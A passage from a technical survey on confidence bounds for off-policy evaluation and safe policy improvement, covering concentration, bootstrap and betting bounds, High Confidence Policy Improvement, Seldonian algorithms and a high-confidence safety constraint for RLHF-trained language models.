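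Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance $\hat V$. In the form that Thomas gives, it is

$$L = \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. With $\hat V = 5.64$ and $\ln 40 \approx 3.689$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{6.45}{\sqrt n} + \frac{86.1}{n} = 0.09,$$

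which gives $n \approx 6{,}900$. At that length the variance term is about 0.078 and the range term about 0.012.

Unlike Hoeffding's bound, this one also tightens when a better estimator lowers the variance without narrowing the range. Doubly robust estimation with a perfect value function cuts the variance per episode to 2.4, but each episode's contribution still ranges from −5.4 to 4.6, a width of 10. The number of episodes required therefore stays at 18,500 under Hoeffding's bound but falls to about 3,900 under the empirical Bernstein bound.

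Longer episodes greatly widen the range of weighted returns. With three decisions, the largest weighted return is $1{,}000 \times 3 = 3{,}000$. Certifying the gap of 0.27 then requires about 185 million episodes with Hoeffding's bound and about 580,000 with the empirical Bernstein bound.

The largest possible weight sometimes comes from cases that rarely occur. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, describe a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but gives it to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. For a policy that treats everyone, nearly all the weights on treated patients are 5, yet $b$ is 1,000. With 5,000 patients, the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone is 1.72, which makes the bound useless because no success rate exceeds 1.

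Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a bound designed for this problem. It replaces every weighted return above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself and applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the results:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(X_i, c) - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_c\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat V_c$ is the sample variance after truncation. Lowering large values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one, provided no weighted return is negative. Suppose the high-risk group is 1% of patients and the treatment works 60% of the time in everyone. A threshold of 5 then lowers the mean by about 0.006 but cuts the range term from 1.72 to 0.009.

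The proof holds only if the threshold $c$ is chosen without using the data that go into the bound. So Thomas sets aside a random fifth of the log, uses it to predict which $c$ will give the highest bound, and computes the bound on the rest. An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues set the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the data used for the bound and set the returns with larger weights to zero, which makes its guarantee only approximate. In the one-decision example, truncation can't help because every non-zero weighted return is exactly 10, and setting aside a fifth of the log raises the number of episodes needed from 6,900 to about 8,600.

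Thomas used the truncated bound to certify an improvement on a digital marketing task built from real data. With 100,000 logged episodes, the 95% lower bound on a new policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the baseline's rate of 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%.

An older bound, introduced by Anderson and later tightened by Massart, uses the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. This helps when the largest possible value is far above those observed. Otherwise, the bound can be loose. In the one-decision example, it requires about 22,800 episodes, more than Hoeffding's bound does.

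### Bounds that rest on an approximation

The average of many independent draws is approximately normal. If it were exactly normal, Student's t would give the bound

$$L = \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the sample standard deviation and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a percentile of the t distribution, about 1.645 for a long log. The range no longer appears, and the requirement drops to

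$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 5.64}{0.09^2} \approx 1{,}900.$$

To have a 90% chance of certifying the policy, instead of an even one, the analyst would need about 6,000 episodes.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the log itself. The analyst draws $n$ weighted returns from the log with replacement, averages them, and repeats this $B$ times, typically 2,000. The simplest version takes the 5th percentile of these averages as the 95% lower bound. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, BCa, adjusts which percentile to take:

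$$\text{percentile} = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z_\delta}{1 - a(z_0 + z_\delta)}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function and $z_\delta = \Phi^{-1}(\delta)$, which is −1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$. The correction $z_0$ is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the fraction of resampled averages that fall below the original average, and $a$ measures skewness and is computed by leaving out one observation at a time. If $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, the formula returns the 5th percentile.

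Neither method guarantees an error rate below $\delta$ for a log of finite length. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on them "semi-safe", meaning that it would be safe if a reasonable but false assumption were true. They argue that the mathematical model of the environment may be false too. For example, if the environment changes over time and the log is long, the normal approximation may introduce less error than the assumption that the environment stays the same.

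They tested the methods on a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, chosen because its long upper tail resembles that of weighted returns. In each of 100,000 trials, they drew between 20 and 2,000 samples and computed 95% lower bounds on the mean. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate was well under 5% with few samples and approached 5% as the number grew, while BCa's stayed near 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the test with a million trials and as few as five samples, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

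The truncated bound's error rate is zero where 5% is allowed, so the bound is more conservative than it needs to be. The good result for BCa is harder to extend to real logs, because this gamma distribution is less skewed than weighted returns can be. Its skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is about 1.4, while the weighted returns in the two-action example have a skewness of 3.7 with one decision and about 38 with three.

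The bootstrap can't represent outcomes that are missing from the log. Suppose a log of the three-decision task contains only one episode that matches the new policy, and all three decisions in it succeeded. Weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's value as 3. Every resample that contains the episode gives the same estimate, and the estimate is undefined for the rest. The bootstrap lower bound is therefore 3, although the policy's true value is 1.8.

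The scaling of returns also affects whether the bound is reliable. In preliminary experiments for *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) found that bootstrapping ordinary importance sampling gave overconfident bounds unless they first rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. Most importance weights are close to zero, so the estimate is usually closer to zero than its mean is. If zero is the worst possible return, this error makes the estimate too low, which is safer than too high.

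Weighted estimators are biased towards the baseline's value, $J(\pi_b)$, but this bias does less harm in a test for improvement than in general. If the new policy is worse than the baseline, the bias raises its estimate towards $J(\pi_b)$ but not past it. A bound on the new policy's value could therefore be wrong without causing a switch to a worse policy.

### Betting, and looking at the data as they arrive

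All the bounds so far assume that the analyst fixed the number of episodes in advance. In practice, an analyst who finds the result inconclusive will be tempted to collect more data and recompute the bound. As Waudby-Smith and colleagues explain, the final sample size then depends on the data, and the 95% guarantee no longer applies. Each recomputation is another chance for the bound to be wrong, and an analyst who recomputed the t bound after every episode, indefinitely, would be certain to see it exceed the true value eventually.

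Bounds based on betting avoid this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the new policy is worth more than some value $m$, for example the baseline's. After $t$ episodes, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i (X_i - m)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend on earlier episodes but not on episode $i$. It must be at least 0 and less than $1/m$, so that wealth stays positive even when $X_i = 0$. On average, each episode multiplies wealth by $1 + \lambda_i(J(\pi_e) - m)$. The game is fair if the new policy is worth exactly $m$ and unfavourable if it is worth less, so the gambler can expect to profit only if the policy is worth more than $m$.

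Ville's inequality limits how lucky a gambler can be in a fair or unfavourable game:

$$\Pr\big(W_t(m) \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and stops on reaching 20. Average wealth at the end can't exceed 1 unit, so the probability of ever reaching 20 can't exceed 1/20. This bound covers the whole game, so the analyst can check after every episode, stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, and still be wrong at most 5% of the time.

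Running the same game for every $m$ gives a lower bound, which is the smallest $m$ against which wealth is still below $1/\delta$. It holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. Statisticians call such a series of bounds a confidence sequence, or describe it as anytime-valid.

In the one-decision example with $m = 0.51$, the best constant stake is about 0.0186. Wealth then rises by 17.6% whenever the log shows a success of the alternative and falls by 0.95% otherwise. The average growth in log wealth per episode is

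$$0.06\ln(1.1765) + 0.94\ln(0.9905) \approx 0.00079,$$

so wealth reaches 20 after about $2.996/0.00079 \approx 3{,}800$ episodes. That is a little over half the empirical Bernstein figure, with a guarantee that also survives repeated looks. The calculation flatters the method somewhat, because finding the best stake requires knowing the true success rate. A real analyst has to learn the stake from earlier episodes. A poor choice delays the result but never invalidates it.

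| Bound | Episodes to certify 0.60 against 0.51 | Holds at every sample size | Allows repeated looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 18,500 | yes | no |
| Truncated, a fifth of the log set aside | 8,600 | yes | no |
| Empirical Bernstein | 6,900 | yes | no |
| Betting, best constant stake | 3,800 | yes | yes |
| Normal approximation | 1,900 | no | no |

Betting bounds don't require knowing the largest weight either. The limit on the stake depends only on $m$, so the rare weights of 1,000 in the treatment example have no effect unless one occurs, in which case a success raises wealth. Waudby-Smith and colleagues developed their version for tasks with one decision. Their version also allows the baseline to change during data collection, as long as the analyst knows its action probabilities at each step. They add a doubly robust correction, capped by a tuning parameter. A higher cap tightens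 the bound in long logs when rewards are predictable, but loosens it in short ones.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) extends these bounds to a choice among $m$ candidate policies. Each candidate gets a lower and an upper bound at error level $\delta/m$, so the chance of any bound ever failing is at most $\delta$. The analyst discards a candidate once its upper bound falls below another candidate's lower bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this rule never discards the best candidate.

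In simulations with ten candidate policies, Molitor compared early stopping with a study whose fixed size was based on an assumed gap between the best policy and the runner-up. Early stopping used about 20% fewer episodes when the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, and 60% to 80% fewer when it was two to three times larger. Most of this saving arose because the fixed study was larger than necessary. The amount of data required scales roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a fixed study planned with the correct gap would have used about 36% fewer episodes in the first case and 75% to 89% fewer in the others. Early stopping achieves much of that reduction without knowing the gap beforehand.

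Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria that tested ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation. Each of the eight candidate policies gave everyone the same treatment. The rule discarded video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users. It needed about 13,000 users, or 85% of the data, to discard the control condition and so establish that at least one policy beat doing nothing. Three candidates remained, including the two that the original study had favoured. The method assumes that each policy's value stays constant over time, which may fail if people tire of a message.

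### Intervals from a model or a value function

Bounds on weighted returns inherit the curse of horizon. A bound on a model-based estimate can avoid it, because the estimate's variance contains no product of ratios over the episode. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance for a long log, which is $\sigma^2/n$ with

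$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{d_t^{\pi_e}(s_t,a_t)}{d_t^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}\big(R_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big)\right].$$

Here $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$, and $V_{t+1}$ is the new policy's expected return from the next step on. In the three-decision example, each step contributes $0.1 \times 10^2 \times 0.24 = 2.4$, for a total of 7.2. Under a normal approximation, certifying the new policy then requires about 270 episodes, compared with about 147,000 for whole-episode importance sampling.

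A model-based bound is reliable only if the model is right. Hanna and colleagues resampled whole episodes, fitted a model of the environment to each resample, simulated the new policy in it, and took the 5th percentile of the results as a lower bound. In two simulated control tasks, this method and a weighted doubly robust version gave tighter bounds from less data than bootstrapped importance sampling did. They also deliberately tested a class of models that could not represent the environment. The purely model-based bound quickly converged to the wrong value, and more data didn't correct it. In their task the error made the bound too low, which is merely wasteful, but a different wrong model could have made it too high. They derived a limit on the size of this bias, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

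In the earlier example with a missing state variable, the model overestimates the new policy, putting its value at 1.68 when the true value is 0.6. With 10,000 episodes, a 95% lower bound from that model would be about 1.64. That is above the baseline's 1.52, so the analyst would certify the worse policy.

Instead of resampling logged episodes, Wang and colleagues generate new ones:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards by counting, and compute the new policy's value $\hat v$ in the resulting model.
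2. Simulate the baseline in this model to produce a synthetic log as long as the real one.
3. Estimate the new policy's value from the synthetic log in the same way, and record how far it falls from $\hat v$.
4. Repeat, and use the spread of these errors to set an interval around $\hat v$.

The method simulates the baseline to learn how much the estimate varies between logs that the baseline could have produced. Unlike resampling whole episodes, it also accepts fragments of episodes. The proof of validity requires coverage of every state and action that the new policy reaches at each step, and it applies only in the limit of a long log.

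In a ten-step task with two states and 100 logged episodes, the new method's nominal 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for resampling episodes, and both contained the true value in over 90% of trials. In a cliff-walking task, where a fall loses 50 points and every other move loses 1, the new method's 95% intervals contained the true value in 72% of trials with 50 episodes, 86% with 100, 88% with 200 and 95% with 500. Each figure comes from only 100 trials, but sampling error can't explain the shortfall at 50 episodes. The intervals at 50 episodes were also wide, averaging 687. Resampling whole episodes reached 93% with 50 episodes, with intervals averaging 944. Both tasks have few states, and the model class is correct by construction, so these failures come purely from short logs.

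Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, avoid relying on a long log. They consider every value function that the log doesn't rule out and take the lowest value that any of them gives the new policy. The test of a candidate $Q$ uses its Bellman residual on each logged transition, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation that the true value function satisfies on average:

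$$\epsilon_i(Q) = R_i + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a' \mid s_i')\,Q(s_i',a') - Q(s_i,a_i).$$

Averaging the squared residuals would penalise even the true function, because individual outcomes are random. The kernel Bellman loss instead multiplies residuals from pairs of transitions, weighted by a function $K$ that measures how similar their states and actions are:

$$\hat L_K(Q) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\epsilon_i(Q)\,K(x_i,x_j)\,\epsilon_j(Q), \qquad x_i = (s_i,a_i).$$

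Here $n$ counts transitions. Random noise in two different transitions averages out, whereas a systematic error in $Q$ shows up in similar situations and accumulates. For the true function, the loss stays below a computable limit $\lambda$ with high probability. The lower bound is therefore

$$L = \min_{Q \in \mathcal F,\ \hat L_K(Q) \le \lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s_0)\,Q(s_0,a)\right],$$

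less a small allowance for averaging over a sample of starting states.

This bound holds at every sample size and doesn't require the baseline's action probabilities, which suits hospital records. It assumes that the class $\mathcal F$ contains the true value function. A larger class makes that more plausible but admits more candidates, which lowers the bound. The horizon still affects the bound, though less severely than with importance weights. The limit $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

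CoinDICE (Dai et al., 2020) also computes the interval by solving an optimisation problem. It varies the weights on the logged transitions, keeping them within a statistically plausible distance of equal weighting, and finds the lowest and highest policy values that result. Like the kernel method, it does not need the baseline's action probabilities, but it relies on function classes rich enough to represent the value function and the ratios between the two policies' state distributions.

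Conformal prediction gives an interval with a finite-sample guarantee and needs no model of the environment, but the interval is for the return of a single new episode. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it contains that return with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the weights are exact. If the weights are estimated, the guaranteed probability falls by half their average absolute error. A doctor can use such an interval to see how widely outcomes may vary between patients, but it can't certify that a new policy is better on average. In the one-decision example, the new policy succeeds 60% of the time, so any 95% interval for one return must include both 0 and 1, however long the log is.

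## The safety test that accepts or rejects a new policy

The bounds described so far are valid if the analyst chose the policy without looking at the data used to compute them. A learning algorithm compares many policies on the log and keeps the one that scores best. If the analyst then computes the bound from the same log, the error rate can be far higher than $\delta$.

### Why the winner of a search looks too good

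Suppose an analyst tests two new policies on one log, each at level $\delta$, and adopts one if it passes. If both are worse than the baseline, each has a chance of up to $\delta$ of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach $2\delta$. With $k$ such policies it can reach $k\delta$, capped at 1. In twenty independent tests at $\delta = 0.05$, at least one bad policy would pass $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of the time. Tests on a single log are usually correlated, which lowers that figure, but a search may test thousands of policies.

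The winning candidate's estimated value is also too high. Suppose ten candidates are all worth 0.51, the same as the baseline in the two-action example, and each has an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.075. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.63, or roughly 1.54 standard errors above the true value. This bias, which economists call the winner's curse, arises because the search favours candidates whose errors happen to be positive, even though each estimate is unbiased before the search.

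Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, give an example with real data. A pharmacy chain had sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 randomly chosen text messages about flu vaccination, or no message. The researchers trained a model on 474,667 of the records and used it to pick the best message for each patient. The model predicted that this would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the 203,429 patients held back from training, the estimated gain was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

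Choosing the policy with the largest estimated gain is especially risky when the baseline can't be improved. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) simulated a treatment that did slightly more harm than good at every level of a patient's score, so the best policy was the baseline of treating nobody. Choosing the score cut-off with the largest estimated gain led to a worse policy than the baseline in more than 80% of runs.

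### One candidate, one test

High Confidence Policy Improvement, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, deals with this by splitting the log:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy using only the training set.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required value. Otherwise return "no solution found", which in practice means keeping the baseline.

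The candidate may depend on the training episodes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the test episodes. For the purposes of the test, it is therefore a policy fixed in advance, so one test at level $\delta$ errs with probability at most $\delta$. A poor search makes "no solution found" more likely but can't break this guarantee.

The search could be any learning algorithm, but Thomas and colleagues designed one that takes the coming test into account. For each policy it considers, it uses the training data to predict the lower bound that the test set would give, $\hat L(\pi)$. It then ranks policies by

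$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} \hat J_{\text{WIS}}(\pi) & \text{if } \hat L(\pi) \ge J_{\min},\\ \hat L(\pi) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the value that the new policy must reach. Among policies that it expects to pass, it prefers the one with the highest weighted importance sampling estimate. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one that comes closest.

With the t bound, for example, the prediction takes the mean and standard deviation from the training set but the number of episodes from the test set. Suppose a log of the one-decision task has 5,000 episodes, 1,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. If the training data happen to give the true mean of 0.60 and the true variance of 5.64 for the policy that always takes the alternative, the predicted bound is

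$$0.60 - 1.645\sqrt{5.64/4{,}000} \approx 0.54.$$

This is above 0.51, so the search predicts that the policy will pass, but its actual chance of passing is about 77%. If the analyst had chosen this policy beforehand and tested it on all 5,000 episodes, the chance would have been about 85%. Splitting the data therefore lowers the chance moderately here, by about 8 percentage points.

### Keeping the candidate close to the baseline

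The winner's curse still affects the training set. When that set is small, the search tends to select a policy that is predicted to pass the safety test easily but then fails it. This wastes the test but does not make it unsafe.

To limit such overfitting, Thomas and colleagues search only among mixtures of the baseline and some other policy $\pi$:

$$\mu_\alpha(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_b(a \mid s).$$

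If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. A small $\alpha$ limits both overfitting and improvement. The algorithm chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, searches with one part left out, scores the result on that part, and keeps the $\alpha$ with the best average score.

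Mixing also shrinks the importance weights, which matters most in long episodes. In the three-decision task, a full switch to always taking the alternative has weights of up to 1,000, while a mixture with $\alpha = 0.1$ has weights of at most $1.9^3 \approx 7$. With the normal approximation and a known baseline value, the number of test episodes needed for an even chance of passing falls from about 147,000 for the full switch to 19,400 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 6,900 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The gain also falls, from 0.27 to 0.135 and 0.027. A team with 10,000 episodes can therefore expect to certify only a small change in this task, even though the full switch would gain ten times as much.

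Bastani and colleagues build the test into the search in a more targeted way. For problems with one decision per person, they derive the policies with the best trade-off between expected gain and expected test statistic. These policies change treatment probabilities most for people whose predicted gain is large compared with the noise in their outcomes. In the vaccination data, the original policy assigned each patient one message, which matched the message sent for only about 4.5% of patients, so roughly 9,000 of the 203,429 test patients provided any information about that policy. A policy that randomised between messages for about half of the patients had a similar estimated gain of 3.5%, and this gain was significant at the 95% level. However, they evaluated a range of policies on the same test patients, and picking one because it passed would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

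### What the new policy has to beat

When the required value $J_{\min}$ is the baseline's value, a firm that has run its baseline for years may know it almost exactly. Usually the analyst has to estimate it. Thomas and colleagues used the estimate as the threshold in their experiments, and Cho and colleagues object that this ignores the uncertainty in the estimate.

The effect of ignoring error in the baseline's estimated value depends on where that estimate comes from. Suppose it comes from a separate log and has the same standard error as the new policy's estimate. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error $\sqrt 2$ times as large as the one used in the test, and a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of about 12%. If both estimates come from the same log, their errors are often in the same direction and partly cancel in the difference.

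It is cleaner to test the difference directly. For each episode, compute

$$\Delta_i = G_i\,(w_i - 1),$$

which has the mean $J(\pi_e) - J(\pi_b)$, and accept the new policy if the lower bound on that mean is at least zero. An episode in which both policies were equally likely to act as they did has a weight of 1 and contributes nothing, so its luck no longer adds noise. For the three-decision mixture with $\alpha = 0.1$, this paired test cuts the required number of episodes from 6,900 to about 3,800. For the full switch it makes almost no difference, since nearly all the noise comes from the large weights.

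Mixing doesn't help when each episode has only one decision. In the paired form, $\Delta_i$ is then proportional to $\alpha$, so a smaller step reduces the gain and the noise equally and is no easier to certify. The truncated bound requires nonnegative values. If returns lie between 0 and 1, $\Delta_i$ is at least −1, so the analyst can add 1 to every value and subtract 1 from the resulting bound.

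### Testing several candidates without breaking the guarantee

Testing only one candidate is risky when a fifth of the log is too little data to choose it well. An analyst can instead test $k$ candidates on the same test set at level $\delta/k$ each, the correction Molitor uses. Under the normal approximation, testing five candidates at 1% each instead of one at 5% doubles the number of episodes a given candidate needs to pass.

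*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to a choice between two treatments. Its algorithm learns rules that follow the baseline wherever the training data don't clearly favour either treatment. It tests up to five such rules, from least to most cautious, and returns the first that passes. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of wrong acceptances stayed at or below the permitted 5%. With 1,000 or more observations, the algorithm found improvements more often than two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method that tested only the best-looking rule did better.

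Cho and colleagues use a smaller correction. Their candidates are cut-offs on a single score, so neighbouring candidates treat almost the same people and tend to pass or fail together. Their method estimates these correlations, simulates how low the worst of the candidates' test statistics would fall by chance, and uses the result to set one threshold for all of them. It also uses a doubly robust estimate of the paired difference. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the method passed candidates more than twice as often as the t-test version of High Confidence Policy Improvement in two simulations, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling experiment. When no candidate could beat the baseline, its error rate stayed within the permitted rate.

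Part of that advantage comes from the estimator. In the two simulations, the regression model behind the doubly robust estimate had the correct form. An analyst can't count on that, so the smaller gain on the French data is probably closer to what to expect. The assumption-free version of High Confidence Policy Improvement never accepted a new policy in these comparisons, but Cho and colleagues ran it with Hoeffding's inequality instead of the tighter truncated bound.

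### Repeating the process

Once a new policy is in use, it produces new episodes, and the whole procedure can start again. Thomas and colleagues call the repeated version Daedalus. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the baseline. In each round, it does the following:

1. Run the accepted policy with the highest estimated value for a fixed number of episodes. Add a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
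2. Search for a candidate and test it as before.
3. If the candidate passes and its estimated value is higher than that of every accepted policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

In each round, the test has at most a $\delta$ chance of accepting a policy below the threshold. Over $k$ rounds, the chance of at least one such error can reach $k\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the guarantee puts no limit on the chance of an error in a run of 20 rounds or more. A user who wants a limit for the whole run has to divide $\delta$ among the rounds. Thomas and colleagues kept the threshold at the initial policy's value throughout, so a later policy can be worse than the one it replaces without counting as an error.

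Emptying the test set throws away useful data. Daedalus2 keeps that data, so its tests become more powerful from round to round, but the proof no longer applies after the first change of policy. The old test episodes determined which policy ran next, and that policy produced new training episodes, which influenced the choice of the next candidate. Daedalus2 therefore tests this candidate partly on data that helped to select it.

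Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2. They argue that this indirect influence is weak and that the truncated bound is conservative enough that it should easily absorb the error. This is a plausible judgement about typical cases, but not a proof.

### The experiments

The experiments with Daedalus2 compared the truncated bound, the t-test and the BCa bootstrap on three tasks, all with $\delta = 0.05$. The first was a four-by-four grid that the agent had to cross in at most ten steps. The second was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build momentum. In the third, the agent chose advertisements for visitors to a website, using data from one of the 20 largest American companies.

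The methods ranked by how much data they needed in the order their assumptions would suggest. In Mountain Car, a single run of the algorithm with the truncated bound found an improvement using 900 episodes, or 400 when it used cross-validation to choose $\alpha$. With 50 episodes and no cross-validation, it never changed the policy. The bootstrap version of Daedalus2 needed as few as 50 episodes, and the t-test needed more than the bootstrap but fewer than the truncated bound.

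Repetition also helped. With 200 episodes in Mountain Car, a single run using the t-test or the bootstrap reached an average normalised return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each accepted policy collects new episodes from the higher-performing part of the policy space, where the next improvement is likely to be, so the data cover the next candidate better. A hospital that has only old records can't benefit from this.

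The test wrongly accepted no policies in the grid or advertising tasks, and its rate of wrong acceptances in Mountain Car was below 0.6%, far less than the permitted 5%. But the advertising task had only ten trials, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 26%. The 100 trials on the grid rule out only rates above 3%.

More importantly, the tasks gave the algorithm few chances to make a mistake. The initial grid policy was designed to leave room for improvement, and in Mountain Car every version found an optimal policy given 5,000 episodes. When most candidates are better than the baseline, even a lax test will rarely accept a bad one. A baseline that is already optimal, as in the simulation by Cho and colleagues, is a much harder test of safety. The experiments also used known action probabilities and environments that stayed the same, so they don't test what happens when those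 conditions fail or the log contains faulty records.

### The Seldonian framework

The same design works for goals other than a higher average return. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it meets their general guarantee, in which the user supplies the measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour. The user can impose several such constraints, each with its own measure $g_i$ and limit $\delta_i$. High Confidence Policy Improvement with the truncated bound is a Seldonian algorithm.

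The framework is meant to move work from the user to the designer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a doctor who wants to avoid dangerously low blood sugar has to penalise it in the reward and guess how large to make the penalty. With a Seldonian algorithm, the doctor only has to specify how to recognise low blood sugar in a record and how much risk of making it more common is acceptable. The designer has to supply a test that works for whatever measure the doctor chooses.

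In 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing, a standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though the reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. Thomas and colleagues also applied the idea outside sequential decisions, predicting the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, while the Seldonian version kept the gap between the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

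This kind of test can reject a policy but can't repair it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) presents a way to regulate policies that someone else has trained. It describes high-probability guarantees as more conservative, but as protecting against the worst outcomes.

### Training language models from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. Developers commonly train these models by asking people which of two responses they prefer, fitting a reward model that predicts these choices, and adjusting the language model to increase its reward. An existing method, Safe RLHF, fits a reward model to judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model to judgements of harm. It then maximises the reward while trying to keep the average cost below a threshold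 $\tau$.

Chittepu and colleagues set some prompts aside and train a candidate policy on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below $\tau$. The multiple depends on $\delta$ and on the number of prompts set aside, and is meant to make the candidate likely to pass the later test. The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above $\tau$, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

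This is an easier statistical problem than evaluating a policy from another policy's log. The candidate generates the test responses itself, so there are no importance weights and no gaps in coverage. The candidate also has to meet a fixed threshold rather than the unknown value of a baseline.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned an unsafe model. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training worked but give little evidence about whether the test would have rejected a bad model.

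A second experiment varied the threshold on a 3-billion-parameter model. Both methods produced safe models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method did at −9 and −12. Each threshold was tested once. The extra caution didn't make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged the response more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

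The main weakness is the cost model. "Safe" here means that the cost model's average score is low enough, so the test can't detect a kind of harm that the model doesn't measure. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people could undermine the guarantee by rephrasing harmful requests to avoid detection.

### Finding an improvement, or only knowing that one exists

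All these methods look for a policy that is provably better than the baseline. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) prove that this is easier than looking for the best policy. They consider $k$ types of people and two treatments, with an equal number of observations of each treatment for each type. A policy counts as improving if it beats giving everyone the same treatment, whichever treatment that is.

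To be sure of the optimal policy, an analyst must work out which treatment is better for every type. If the smallest difference is $\tau$ and the outcomes have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2\ln(2k/\delta)}{\tau^2}$$

observations of each treatment for each type. With 100 types, $\sigma = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 265. If the two treatments are equally good for even one type, no amount of data will settle the matter. An improving policy needs only one type that clearly does better with the first treatment and one that clearly does better with the second. The same $n$ is then enough, however small the differences are for everyone else.

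Finding out whether an improving policy exists can be easier still. Among thousands of types, the treatment may appear to help more of them, or help them more strongly, than chance could explain, even if nobody can tell which apparent successes are real. Bastani and colleagues construct cases in which one observation of each treatment per type is enough to establish that an improving policy exists, while the number needed to find one grows with the number of types. They prove this only for algorithms that treat types in order of how strong the evidence for each one looks. This restriction is natural, but it leaves open whether another algorithm could do better.

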